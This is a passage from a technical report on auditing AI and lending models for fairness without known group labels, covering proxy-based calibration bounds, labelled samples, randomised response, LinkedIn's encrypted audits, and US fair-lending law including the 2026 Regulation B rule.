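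The third task is to detect pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, in 127,118 chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset. Race and sex were hidden, and the proxies predicted them from the image. The data split comes from *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023).

These are the multicalibration ceilings when the model was a decision tree:

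| Task | Largest proxy error | Ceiling before correction | Ceiling after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12.2% (White women) | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Public insurance | 7.9% (women) | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Chest X-rays | 9.2% (White patients) | 0.42 | 0.13 |

After correction, each ceiling is only slightly above the largest proxy error, so most of the ceiling is probably the allowance for people the proxy misclassifies. Further correction can't remove that allowance unless the model becomes much more accurate.

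The proxies for the insurance task were good because the data include a column on whether a person has given birth in the past 12 months, which helps to predict sex. Such a column is unusual, and an auditor of car loans would have nothing like it.

Bharti and colleagues' figures prove that the tree was badly calibrated, though they treat the first X-ray ceiling, 0.42, only as a warning that it might be. No proxy was wrong for more than 9.2% of the X-rays, so the tree's calibration error on some proxy group was at least 0.33. By the lower limit, its error on the corresponding real group was at least 0.24. After the correction, the error on every real group was at most 0.13, so in this case the correction definitely helped the worst-served group.

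Most of the other models didn't need correcting. On the X-rays, a logistic regression and a neural network had uncorrected ceilings of about 0.11 and 0.12. Both had an error of about 0.03 on the proxy groups, and patching made almost no difference. On the census tasks, logistic regression and random forests were also well calibrated from the start. The regression for multiaccuracy didn't help any model, because all of them were already nearly unbiased on every group.

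This fits a much larger set of experiments with known groups. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times. On tabular data, the algorithms did not improve the worst group's calibration for simple neural networks. They helped models that were poorly calibrated to begin with, as well as large image and language models. The results depended heavily on the algorithms' settings, and badly chosen settings led to overfitting. Standard recalibration methods that ignore groups sometimes did nearly as well.

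The fall from 0.42 to 0.13 is therefore partly due to starting with a bad model. The corrected tree still had a higher ceiling than the two uncorrected X-ray models, so a hospital would have done better to choose one of those.

### Small groups pass automatically

A group's share-weighted error can't exceed its share of the population, so any group below 13% of the population satisfies an upper bound of 0.13, however bad the predictions for it are.

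Even a much lower certificate can allow large errors. Suppose a group makes up 5% of patients, the proxy is wrong for 2.7% of patients, the model's MSE is 0.15, and the error on the proxy group is 0.005. The two limits on the proxy's mistakes are 0.027 and 0.064, so the certificate uses the smaller one and equals 0.027 + 0.005 = 0.032. Dividing by the group's share gives 0.64, which means the predictions for members could be off by 64 percentage points on average.

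In the worst case for 10,000 patients, the group has 500 members and the proxy finds only 230 of them. The model scores the other 270 close to zero, but all of them return to hospital, so their errors add up to almost 270. The errors for the 230 members in the proxy group add another 50. The total is about 320, an average of about 64 percentage points per member.

The last column of this table divides the proxy error by the group's actual share. If the MSE is at least as large as the proxy error, the result is the lowest upper limit the bound could give an auditor on calibration error within the group, for a model that is perfectly calibrated on the proxy group. Hansen and colleagues list the group sizes for the income data, and Glocker and colleagues give them for the X-rays. Bharti and colleagues followed Hansen and colleagues in choosing groups for the census tasks.

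| Group | Share | Proxy error | Lowest within-group ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Income data** | | | |
| White women | 28.6% | 12.2% | 43 points |
| Asian people | 16.7% | 6.0% | 36 points |
| Black adults | 4.3% | 4.4% | no information |
| Multiracial people | 4.2% | 4.7% | no information |
| Black women | 2.2% | 2.7% | no information |
| **Chest X-rays** | | | |
| White patients | 78% | 9.2% | 12 points |
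| Women | 42% | 2.7% | 6 points |
| Asian patients | 15% | 6.8% | 46 points |
| Black patients | 7% | 3.9% | 54 points |
| Black women | 3.5% | 2.0% | 57 points |

The certificate is useful for women in the X-ray data, who are a large group with an accurate proxy. The model's calibration error on the proxy groups was about 0.03, so the within-group ceiling for women is about 14 points.

The proxy for Black women in the income data misclassifies 2.7% of people, more than the 2.2% that a proxy putting nobody in the group would misclassify. The certificate gives information about this group only if the model's MSE is below about 0.018. A model that puts 10% of people on the wrong side of a 0.5 cut-off cannot meet this condition, because each of those people has a squared error of at least 0.25, which makes the MSE at least 0.025.

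The errors of the income proxies are small as fractions of the whole population, which is how Bharti and colleagues describe them. But a proxy for a rare group can have a low error rate just because the group has few members to miss. In the X-ray data, the proxy for Black women has the lowest error rate in the table, but the highest relative to the size of the group.

An auditor who wants to certify a within-group error of at most 5 points needs a proxy error rate of at most 5% of the group's share, even if the model is perfectly calibrated on the proxy group. For a group with a 5% share, the proxy can be wrong for at most one person in 400. None of the race proxies in the table comes close to this standard.

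Even with unlimited records of features and outcomes, the proxy for Black women would still be wrong for 2.7% of people, and the certificate would still be uninformative. Small samples are the usual reason for weighting by share, but they don't cause the problem here.

### Dividing by the group's share

Futami and Ishida faced a similar choice of measure in their 2026 work on multicalibration, where the groups are known but individual outcomes are missing. Their main measure is not divided by the group's share, and they warn that it can be small for a small group even when the group's predictions are far off. It is even more lenient than the measure Bharti and colleagues use, because it takes the largest error in any single combination of group and score range instead of adding up the errors across score ranges. If a group with a 5% share is spread evenly over ten score ranges, the measure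 can't exceed 0.005 for that group.

Futami and Ishida therefore also report the largest calibration error of any group. To calculate it, they add up each group's errors over the score ranges, divide by the group's share, and take the largest result. Hansen and colleagues also report the worst group's calibration error, but they leave out groups that make up less than 0.5% of the data.

Futami and Ishida can calculate the shares because they know who belongs to each group. In the proxy setting, the auditor lacks this information, but the proxy developer has it and could report each group's share along with the proxy's error rate. The auditor could then publish a within-group ceiling for every group and state which groups the certificate does not cover. This would be far more informative than a single figure for the whole collection, which doesn't show which groups have the weakest protection.

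### Proxy errors measured on another population

Like the equalized-odds ceilings, this bound requires the proxy's error rate to be the same in the audit data as in the developer's records. In the experiments, the audit data and the developer's records came from the same dataset. A hospital that uses someone else's proxy cannot be sure that the error rates match.

A proxy's overall error rate can differ between datasets even if its accuracy within each group stays the same. In two chest X-ray collections compared by Glocker and colleagues, Black patients account for 7% of the X-rays in CheXpert and 19% in MIMIC-CXR. Suppose a proxy misses 40% of Black patients and wrongly includes 1.2% of other patients. Its error rate is 3.9% in CheXpert and 8.6% in MIMIC-CXR. Even if calibration on the proxy group were perfect, an auditor who used the 3.9% figure for MIMIC-CXR would report a ceiling of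 21 points on calibration error among Black patients, when the correct ceiling is 45.

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* reports that models trained to detect race from chest X-rays also performed strongly on other datasets, which is some evidence that such proxies transfer well. But the study measured performance by AUC, which does not depend on how common each group is. A proxy's error rate can therefore double while its AUC stays the same, as roughly happens in the example above.

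A change in the share of people the proxy puts in the group is one warning sign the auditor can look for without any labels. In the example, that share rises from about 5% of patients in the first collection to 12% in the second. But similar shares would not prove that the error rate is the same, since an increase in missed members can offset an increase in wrongly included non-members.

The proxy's measured error rate is also subject to sampling error. If the developer tests a proxy on 1,000 people and finds 27 mistakes, the measured rate is 2.7%, but the true rate could easily be 3.7%. For the group with a 5% share, this would raise the within-group ceiling from 64 points to 84. The auditor should therefore use the upper end of a confidence interval for the error rate.

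Developers could make their proxies easier to reuse by reporting the fraction of members the proxy misses and the fraction of non-members it wrongly includes. An auditor who knows the group's share of the local population, perhaps from a census, could then work out the proxy's overall error rate there. This assumes that both fractions are the same in the local population as in the developer's, and the auditor would need some true group labels to check that.

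## Getting true labels for a few people, or without seeing them

If a lender asks a few hundred randomly chosen applicants which group they belong to, it has the group, decision and outcome for the same people, which no amount of unlabelled data can provide. It can then estimate approval gaps, error-rate gaps and calibration errors, and the only remaining uncertainty is sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows.

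### How many labels are enough

Suppose the random sample includes n₁ group members and n₀ other applicants, and the lender approves about the same fraction r of each. The margin of error for the approval gap, meaning half the width of a 95% confidence interval, is

margin = 1.96 × √( r(1 − r) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₀) )

For a group with a 5% share and rates near 50%, this gives:

| Random sample | Members in it | Margin for approval gap | Margin for true positive gap |
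|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | ±14 points | ±20 points |
| 10,000 | 500 | ±4.5 points | ±6.4 points |

The last column assumes that half of each group would repay, so only half of the people can be used for that estimate. If the approval rates are near 90%, the margins for the approval gap fall to about 8.5 and 2.7 points. A margin of 2 points at rates near 50% would take about 50,000 labels.

A thousand labels are often more useful than the alternatives. For a group of this size, the proxy certificate in the earlier hospital example allowed predictions to be off by 64 points on average. If the squared errors of the 50 labelled members average 0.15, like those of the other patients, the sample measures the group's average error to within about 11 points. It gives a much less precise estimate of calibration at each score, because 50 people spread over ten scores leave an average of only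 five at each.

Almost all the sampling error comes from the 50 members, so labelling more non-members hardly helps. A lender with a proxy can ask a larger share of likely members, then weight each answer by the inverse of that person's chance of being asked. With 500 members and 500 non-members, the margin would be about 6 points if all members had the same chance of selection. But members whom the proxy misses are rarely asked, and their answers carry large weights, so a few of them can change the result a lot.

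### Using the labels to check a proxy

The true gap lies between the weighted and regression estimates if two covariances have the same sign, but we can't check this using unlabelled records alone. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* proposes checking the signs on a small labelled subset, then calculating both estimates from all the records.

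The researchers tested this on voters in six southern US states where voter files include self-reported race. They trained a model to predict who would vote in 2016, using features such as age and household income. In each state they took 150,000 voters, kept the race labels of only 1,500, and bounded the gaps between Black voters and others in predicted turnout, true positive rate and false positive rate.

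The ranges contained the true gap every time, after allowing for sampling error, and almost always showed its direction. They were on average 3.8 times, and up to 5.5 times, narrower than the assumption-free ranges of Kallus and colleagues. On COMPAS, with labels for 613 of 1,226 defendants, they were 1.7 times narrower on average.

This comparison favours the new method, because Kallus and colleagues' ranges use no linked labels. Those ranges ran from about −50 to +50 points, so a range 3.8 times narrower is still roughly 26 points wide. If a quarter of the 1,500 labelled voters are Black, comparing them with the other labelled voters would give the gap in predicted turnout to within about 6 points either way, a range of 12. The labels may therefore be more useful on their own for measuring a gap.

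The combination worked better for training models. The researchers trained models on Florida voters to keep a gap below a chosen limit, using the labelled voters to enforce the covariance conditions and all the voters to enforce the limit. These models stayed within the limit on new data in all 12 experiments, while models trained on the labelled voters alone never did.

### Filling in what is missing

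Semi-supervised auditing combines a few complete records with many incomplete ones. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) presents a method for audits where everyone's group is known but few people's outcomes are recorded. This shortage is common in medicine, where a clinician may need ten minutes to read a single discharge summary.

The method fits a separate regression for each group to predict the missing outcomes from the model's score and other patient data, then averages the predictions over everyone without a recorded outcome. With enough labels, the result is right even if the regression fits the data poorly. If it fits well, the result is also more precise than an estimate from the labelled patients alone. In an audit of a model that identifies depression from health records, the method cut the variance by up to 64%, equivalent to having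 2.8 times as many labelled patients. But the labelled patients must be a random sample, with enough of them in each group.

The same idea works when the group labels are missing. The formula for the error of the weighted estimate also gives a correction. If p is a calibrated probability of belonging to group a, and r is the overall approval rate, then

true gap = weighted gap + E[(g − p)(D − r)] / (P(a) · P(b))

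The auditor can calculate the weighted gap from all the records and estimate the correction from the labelled ones, without assuming that the proxies are accurate or that either covariance has a particular sign. Only the part of group membership that the proxies fail to explain adds noise. If the proxies explain 60% of the variation, as names and addresses did in the tax study, the margin of error shrinks to √0.4, or 63%, of what it was. For a group with a 5% share and 1,000 labels, the margin falls from 14 points to 9.

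### Estimating totals without classifying individuals

An approval gap depends only on how many group members were approved and how many were refused. Quantification, a branch of machine learning, estimates such totals directly. Fabris, Esuli and colleagues applied it to fairness audits in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021).

Their auditor has a small labelled dataset with people's features and groups, and runs the lender's model on it. Among the labelled people whom the model approves, the auditor measures h, the fraction of members that a proxy finds, and u, the fraction of non-members that it wrongly includes. Among the approved people in the unlabelled data, it follows that

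true share of members = (share the proxy counts − u) / (h − u)

The auditor then does the same for the refused applicants. Suppose a lender approves 600 people and refuses 400, and the proxy has h = 80% and u = 10% in both sets. The proxy labels 24% of the approved and 45% of the refused as members. The corrected shares are 20% and 50%, or 120 approved members and 200 refused ones. The approval rates are 37.5% for members and 70.6% for others, a gap of 33 points. Without the correction, the gap would appear to be 23 points. The method works even if the proxy's mistakes are related to the decision, because the auditor measures h and u separately for approved and refused people.

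The method that did best overall in the tests averages everyone's probability of membership to estimate the group's share, adjusts each probability to fit that share, and repeats until the share settles. Fabris and colleagues compared it with other methods in over 700,000 estimates on three datasets: Adult, COMPAS, and the records of 30,000 credit card customers of a Taiwanese bank. The table shows the average error in the demographic parity gap, in percentage points. "Labelled gap" means assuming that the audit data has the same gap as the labelled data.

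| | Weighting | Repeated adjustment | Labelled gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Audit data shifted** | | | |
| Adult | 29.9 | 5.5 | 39.7 |
| COMPAS | 33.7 | 16.9 | 34.9 |
| Credit cards | 32.5 | 19.0 | 33.4 |
| **No shift** | | | |
| Adult | 1.2 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| COMPAS | 3.0 | 13.5 | 2.9 |
| Credit cards | 1.6 | 5.3 | 1.6 |

When the labelled people resembled those in the audit, the auditor could have used the gap measured among them, without a proxy. Repeated adjustment helped when the group's share among the approved or the refused had changed since the labelling. But the researchers created that change by resampling, which kept the mix of features the same within each combination of group and decision, as the correction requires. Real populations can change in other ways, so the 5.5-point error on Adult is probably close to a best case.

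Quantification can also offer some privacy. In the same tests, one method estimated group totals well even when its underlying classifier was worse than chance at guessing individuals' groups. This protects people only from misuse of that classifier, since anyone with the labelled data could train a better one.

### Why volunteers are not a random sample

Most companies with some labels got them from volunteers. Suppose a lender approves half of a group's members and half of its other applicants, and surveys them all. If 10% of approved members answer but only 5% of refused members do, the lender will have approved two thirds of the members who answer. If non-members answer at the same rate whatever the decision, the survey will show a 17-point gap in approval rates where none exists. Surveying more applicants in the same way would not remove this error.

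LinkedIn tried to correct for this in its voluntary survey. It used other features to estimate each person's chance of answering, called a propensity score, and gave more weight to respondents whose chance was low. Osoba and colleagues report that the reweighted estimates had the correct direction but that their size "proved difficult to calibrate". Each AI system would also have needed its own propensity models, so LinkedIn rejected the approach.

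In the lender's survey, the chance of answering depends on race as well as on the decision. The lender can't include race in the propensity model because it doesn't know the race of the people who didn't answer, so better modelling alone wouldn't solve the problem.

LinkedIn's figures show that survey volunteers can differ substantially from members in general. Among survey respondents, about 35% of White members and 33% of Black members held senior roles. In a random sample of US members, whose race was estimated, the figures were 23% and 22%. The gap between the two groups was similar, at 1.2 points in the survey and 1.4 in the random sample, but an auditor could not have known that in advance.

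Choosing at random whom to ask solves only part of the problem, because people can still decline. Fabris and colleagues cite a field study in which 28% of patients felt uncomfortable telling a clerk their race, and Black patients were less comfortable than White patients. If 30% of a group's members decline and the lender approved 60% of those who answer, its approval rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 42% to 72%. The lender can narrow that range by raising the response rate, but not by inviting more people at the same response rate.

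### Randomised response

People may be more willing to answer if nobody can be sure that the recorded answer is theirs. Randomised response changes some answers at random, by a known rule, and then corrects the totals. With k possible answers, the rule is

chance of keeping the true answer = e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1)

chance of switching to any particular other answer = 1 / (e^ε + k − 1)

The parameter ε sets the strength of the protection. Any recorded answer is at most e^ε times as likely to come from a person of one race as from a person of another. LinkedIn uses six racial categories and ε = 4.5, so it keeps 94.74% of answers and spreads the remaining 5.26% evenly across the other five categories, 1.05% to each.

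Suppose 10,000 people answer and 500 of them are Black. On average, 474 of the 500 keep their answer and 100 of the other 9,500 switch to "Black", so the records show 574 Black people, or 5.74%. The auditor can undo this with the formula used in quantification, because the noise acts like a proxy with known error rates:

true share = (5.74% − 1.05%) / (94.74% − 1.05%) = 5.0%

The correction matters even when few answers change. About 17% of the people recorded as Black in this example are not Black, because some of the switched answers come from a much larger group. If a lender approved 30% of Black applicants and 60% of others, the gap in the uncorrected records would be about 25 points instead of 30. Applying the formula separately to approved and refused applicants recovers the 30-point gap. Osoba and colleagues describe how LinkedIn adds the noise but not how to correct for it in this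 way. A correction would make little difference to LinkedIn's results, since most of its race data are estimates from names and addresses.

Stronger protection makes the estimate less precise. In the example, the margin of error for the group's share is ±0.43 points with no noise and ±0.49 points at ε = 4.5. At ε = 1 it is ±3.1 points, too wide to be useful for a group with a 5% share. The researchers say 4.5 is near the upper limit of what the literature considers a strong guarantee by itself, and they also rely on other safeguards.

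### Computing on encrypted records

LinkedIn's main safeguard is secure two-party computation, which lets two parties calculate a result from their combined data without either seeing the other's data. Both parties are teams inside the company. The Responsible AI team holds the probability that each member belongs to each of six racial groups, based on BISG and the noisy survey answers. The product team holds the scores and outcomes of the AI system being tested.

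1. The Responsible AI team slightly lowers very high probabilities, so that survey answers don't stand out from BISG estimates. It then encrypts the member IDs and probabilities, sends them to the product team, and deletes its own readable copy.
2. The product team encrypts the IDs a second time, shuffles the rows and sends them back. It also sends its own table, with encrypted IDs and encrypted test results.
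3. The Responsible AI team adds its encryption to the IDs in that second table. The order of the two encryptions does not affect the result, so it can match the rows without learning whose they are. It then deletes the IDs.
4. The Responsible AI team decrypts the race probabilities, which no longer have names attached, and uses them to calculate weighted sums of the encrypted test results.
5. The product team decrypts the sums and divides them to get an average for each group.

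Step 4 works because the encryption is additively homomorphic, which means that a team can add encrypted numbers, or multiply them by known ones, without decrypting them. Suppose three members have probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 of belonging to a group, and test results of 1, 0 and 1. The results weighted by probability add up to 1.4 and the probabilities add up to 1.6, so the group's average is 87.5%. Before sending the two sums, the Responsible AI team multiplies both by the same random number, say 350. The product team sees only 490 and 560, which give the same ratio.

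Neither team ever sees a member's identity, race probabilities and test result together. Individual race probabilities become readable in step 4, but the Responsible AI team can never read individual test results.

LinkedIn has published results for two systems. One ranks members. To get enough data for this test, the researchers combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into a single group. They found no significant sign that the system ranked this group too low in the top six positions. The other system recommends items to members. The confidence intervals for the quality of its recommendations overlapped for all six racial groups, but every group's score was below 80% of the average for the full test data. The researchers think this is probably because they had to leave out members outside the US and in some states with strict privacy laws.

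### What encryption leaves uncorrected

Encryption protects the labels, but the calculation still weights by BISG probabilities and has all the errors of that method. Osoba and colleagues tested the encrypted calculation on artificial data and got within 0.0003 of the right answers. Their test shows that encryption adds almost no error to the weighted estimate, but not whether that estimate is close to the true gap.

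Weighting understated the gap in the North Carolina voter file by more than half, and it would have done the same with encrypted records. The researchers warn that members whose race is hard to predict from their names and addresses shrink the measured gaps towards zero. They also note that their confidence intervals account for sampling error but not for errors in BISG.

LinkedIn's rule for detecting bias is lenient as well, because LinkedIn reports a disparity only if the groups' confidence intervals don't all overlap. For example, two groups with averages of 50 and 55, each with a margin of error of 3 points, have overlapping intervals. But the margin of error for their difference is 4.2 points, so a standard test would find the 5-point gap significant. LinkedIn's finding of "low bias" therefore means that it found no large gaps using a test likely to understate them.

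The same protocol could use better labels than inferred race. Xin and colleagues suggest privacy-preserving data linkage, which would let a company match its records to true labels held by someone else. The audit would then avoid BISG's errors, but the people who appear in both sets of records might not be a random sample.

### Airbnb and Meta

Airbnb launched Project Lighthouse in 2020 to study whether guests of different races could book equally successfully. An outside partner judges each guest's perceived race, since that is what a host would act on. Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2025) uses the booking success rate, the share of attempted reservations that end in a confirmation. Fortune's *airbnb discrimination study finds evidence of racial bias* (2022) reports that the 2021 rate was 91.4% for guests perceived as Black and 94.1% for those perceived as White, in a sample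 of 750,000 requests where race was judged from first name and profile photo. Requests from guests perceived as Black therefore failed almost one and a half times as often, although the gap in success rates was only 2.7 points.

Airbnb later said that success rates had improved after it changed its platform. Airbnb's *2024 update*, an undated web page, describes Lighthouse as "a tool we use". The page is good evidence that the project lasted until 2024, but it doesn't establish that it still runs in late 2026.

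Meta agreed in 2022 to build the ad-delivery system described earlier. The system adds noise to group totals, whereas LinkedIn adds it to individual survey answers before any calculation. Meta also worked with the polling firm YouGov to survey users about their race outside its platforms, using secure computation to protect the answers. Osoba and colleagues cite technical descriptions of Meta's system from 2021 and 2023, which cannot show whether it still operates.

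### Objections to collecting or inferring labels

Andrus and Villeneuve's *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* describes several objections to gathering such data, beyond privacy, that would remain even if no label ever leaked.

The categories may misrepresent people. BISG can only use the census categories, so it can't separate Pacific Islanders from the larger Asian American population. A form with two genders leaves out non-binary people. An audit that uses such categories can miss discrimination against the groups they merge or omit. Inferring labels makes this worse, because people usually don't know which label they were given and can't correct it.

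Another concern is surveillance. Governments and companies have often collected the most data about the groups with the least power, sometimes in the name of helping them, and data gathered for one purpose can later be used for another. Andrus and Villeneuve describe a US tool built to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending, which the government later used to help decide whom to move to home confinement during the pandemic. According to Fabris and colleagues, BISG was also repurposed. It was meant for measuring disparities across populations, but was later used to identify individual borrowers who might be owed money in discrimination settlements. Those borrowers may have welcomed this, but it shows that a tool made for group estimates can easily be used to label individuals.

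Andrus and Villeneuve also object that whoever holds the data decides what counts as unfair. A company can choose the categories, the criterion and the threshold, then announce that its system passed. LinkedIn's overlap rule illustrates the risk, even if the company chose it in good faith.

The usual reply is that discrimination stays hidden without demographic data. Andrus and Villeneuve accept much of this, noting that many US states and localities failed to record race in early Covid-19 data, which obscured how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were. They ask who should control the data. Encryption can stop a company from learning an individual's race, but it gives that person no say over which categories are used or what is done with the results.

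Andrus and Villeneuve therefore recommend data cooperatives, in which members pool their data and govern it together, and data trusts, in which an independent trustee manages it for them. Some Indigenous nations already run their own data collection and have replaced outside definitions of membership, such as "blood quantum", with their own. But payments for data may mostly attract people who need the money, and data from volunteers can reveal things about similar people who never agreed to share anything. Andrus and Villeneuve also doubt that companies will work with such bodies unless someone outside compels them to.

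These objections apply more strongly to inferring everyone's race than to asking a random sample. An auditor who asks 1,000 people can explain the purpose, let them describe themselves, accept refusals and delete the answers afterwards. A company that runs BISG on millions of customers usually does none of this, and gets a less reliable estimate for large groups. But for a group that makes up 5% of the population, a sample of 1,000 gives a margin of error of 14 points, so protecting small groups means asking many more of their members for sensitive information.

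## What the law lets auditors collect and what an audit can claim

Asking a random sample of people for their group labels usually gives better evidence than guessing them. Whether a company may ask, and has any reason to, depends on the law.

### Who may ask for race in US lending

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 barred lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and Congress added race, age and other characteristics in 1976. Regulation B, which implements the act, is the main reason lenders usually have race and sex on file only for mortgages. The duty to collect this information for mortgages comes from the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, as *Comment for 1002.5* explains in the official commentary of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB).

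Small-business lending is moving towards recording group labels, but in less detail than the CFPB once planned. The CFPB's Regulation B web page, *12 CFR Part 1002*, describes a May 1, 2026 rule that dropped the finer race and ethnicity categories, along with data on prices and reasons for denial. Lenders have until January 1, 2028 to comply (CFPB, 2026). An auditor with only these records could compare approval rates between broad racial groups, but not interest rates.

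For other loans, a lender may collect race for a self-test, provided it doesn't use the answers to evaluate applicants. Lenders are wary of doing this. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how US lenders check for discrimination. One lawyer said that testing without a legal mandate can create extra legal risk, presumably because a lender that finds a gap then has evidence against itself. Many lenders instead use BISG to infer race from surnames and addresses. A CFPB white paper had indicated that they could, which Black and colleagues call a "tacit path" to testing.

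### The Ally settlement

The CFPB relied on BISG in its 2013 case against Ally, one of the largest car finance companies in the US. Ally bought loans from over 12,000 dealers. It set a minimum interest rate for each borrower based on risk, then let dealers add a markup of up to 2.5 percentage points and rewarded them for doing so.

The loan records did not include race. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2013), the bureau and the Department of Justice calculated BISG probabilities for the borrowers and used them directly in their statistical models. They estimated that African-American borrowers paid 0.29 percentage points more in markup than similar white borrowers, Hispanic borrowers 0.20 points more, and Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers 0.22 points more. Ally settled without admitting or denying the findings. It paid $80 million in compensation and an $18 million penalty, according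 to Bloomberg Law's *Ally to Pay $98 Million to Settle Claims By CFPB, DOJ* (2013).

The National Automobile Dealers Association questioned the proxy method at the time, according to American Banker's *CFPB, DOJ Using Force to Change Auto Lending Industry*. The criticism has some merit. Using probabilities directly avoids thresholding errors, but an ordinary regression on them would overstate the gap if dealers in mostly Black areas charged borrowers of every race more. Xin and colleagues cite two studies of mortgage data in which regressions with BISG overstated racial gaps, and other work in which proxies understated them.

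The settlement also required Ally to repeat the analysis every year, using the agencies' methods unless the agencies approved a change. Ally had to compensate borrowers again if a group's gap was statistically significant and reached an agreed target, so any bias in the method would have affected later payments too. Such penalties are easier to defend when investigators have checked their assumptions on people who reported their own race, as Elzayn and colleagues did for tax audits.

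### The 2026 change to Regulation B

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race. Disparate impact means applying a neutral policy that harms one group disproportionately, without an adequate business justification. The finding against Ally concerned the effects of a general policy on markups, and the CFPB said no legitimate business need justified that policy.

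Regulation B had recognized disparate impact since 1977. The CFPB ended that recognition in a final rule published in the Federal Register on April 22, 2026, and effective July 21. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) bases this change on the wording of the statute. The Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act partly because that act forbids actions that "otherwise make unavailable" a home, which refers to effects. ECOA only forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics.

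Opponents reply that the Court also allowed disparate-impact claims under a section of the Fair Housing Act on property transactions that doesn't mention effects either. They also point out that congressional reports from the 1970s endorsed an effects test for credit. The CFPB answers that nearby provisions of the housing law implied disparate-impact liability but nothing in ECOA does, and that the reports cannot override ECOA's text.

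The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. According to the CFPB, two federal appeals courts have accepted such claims with little analysis, and two others have assumed without deciding that they are possible. Black and colleagues read the same case law more favourably, writing that courts have consistently found that ECOA covers disparate impact.

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations have challenged the rule in court (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026). Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the amended regulation applies while the case continues. Briefing is scheduled to run until January 12, 2027, and the losing side will probably appeal.

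Under the amended regulation, even a perfectly measured approval gap does not establish a violation by itself. A neutral criterion is unlawful only if it stands in for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage people. Some commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may still use proxies to check their own compliance. The bureau declined, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. The rule therefore neither forbids nor endorses testing with BISG.

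Other laws still give lenders reasons to test for disparate impact. The Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, still allows disparate-impact claims. Some state laws also impose disparate-impact liability, and the CFPB acknowledged that it has no authority over them. Federal law therefore gives the clearest reason to test in mortgage lending, where lenders already have group labels. For car loans and credit cards, where an auditor usually has only proxies, the legal reason to test now depends much more on state law and the outcome of the lawsuit.

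### Testing whether a feature stands in for race

In these rules, "proxy" can mean a feature that a lender's model might use to treat groups differently, as well as the proxy an auditor uses to measure a gap. Checking a model's features for the first kind takes less data than measuring a gap, because the auditor needs only the features and group labels, not decisions or outcomes. That data could come from a separate dataset about similar people.

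Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes such a test. Sharma works at Upstart, a lending company. The test divides a feature's values into ranges and finds the range in which group members are most concentrated. It flags the feature if their share there reaches a threshold T:

T = B · P(g) / (1 − P(g) + B · P(g))

B sets how many times more common those values must be among members than among non-members. With B = 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the population and 37% for one that makes up 3%. A fixed threshold of 95% would almost never flag a feature for the smaller group, because the feature's values would have to be about 614 times more common among members than among non-members.

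Lenders usually have only inferred labels for this test too. Calibrated race probabilities pull the measured share in each range towards the group's overall share, so a feature that reveals race can appear not to. Sharma suggests lowering the threshold to compensate.

Even with true labels, the test cannot show why a lender chose a feature, and the lender's intention is decisive under the amended regulation. Credit scores also differ between racial groups, but lenders generally treat them as legitimate because they help predict repayment.

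### How lenders test in practice

Every interviewee from a lender covered by these laws told Black and colleagues about a dedicated fair-lending team. The team usually starts by sorting models by risk, and it looks most closely at those used to decide who gets a loan or at what price. It reviews the models' features, often using green, yellow and red lists, and then compares outcomes between groups for the riskiest models.

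Lenders use different criteria. Many compare approval rates or average scores, but one compares each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate, and considers the model low-risk if it would not widen the historical difference between groups. This is close to checking that the model is unbiased on each group, so the model in the first lending example would pass despite its large gap in true positive rates.

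Many lenders keep demographic data from their modellers to avoid disparate treatment. Sometimes the modellers cannot see the test results either, so they learn that a model needs changing but not how. One lender gives its modellers a tool that estimates bias without revealing anyone's race, but limits how often they can run it, because a modeller who could try 150 versions might work out the hidden demographic information from the results.

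When a model shows a disparity, many lenders look for an alternative with a smaller one. Most do this by removing one feature at a time and retraining, although a few train thousands of models and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1–2% of the best. Business managers make the final decision, and some modelling teams reject any loss of accuracy. According to one engineer, credit model testing mostly covers only race and sex because regulators have accepted that.

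The interviewees considered regular examinations by regulators a much stronger motive than the threat of private lawsuits. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review." Most participants came through the researchers' contacts and referrals, and many people approached did not take part, so lenders with weak programmes may be missing from the study. The interviews took place before the 2026 rule, so they cannot show whether lenders have since reduced their testing.

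### Insurance, hiring and the European Union

Insurance regulators have been more explicit about inferred race. Xin and colleagues report that Colorado's draft testing framework for insurers and New York's Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 both contemplate its use. Under several emerging frameworks, insurers may determine group membership from data they already have or infer it with accepted statistical methods. Permitted methods can still produce inaccurate estimates, as the errors in the North Carolina premium data showed.

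New York City's Local Law 144 requires published bias audits of automated hiring tools. According to Tomar (2025), *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, an audit must compare selection rates by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these, and must report the number of people whose category is unknown. That number shows readers how much data is missing. An employer that guessed every missing category would reduce it to zero without learning anything about those people.

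The city's rules also allow auditors to leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data. An audit of 10,000 applicants could therefore omit a group of 190 people from its results.

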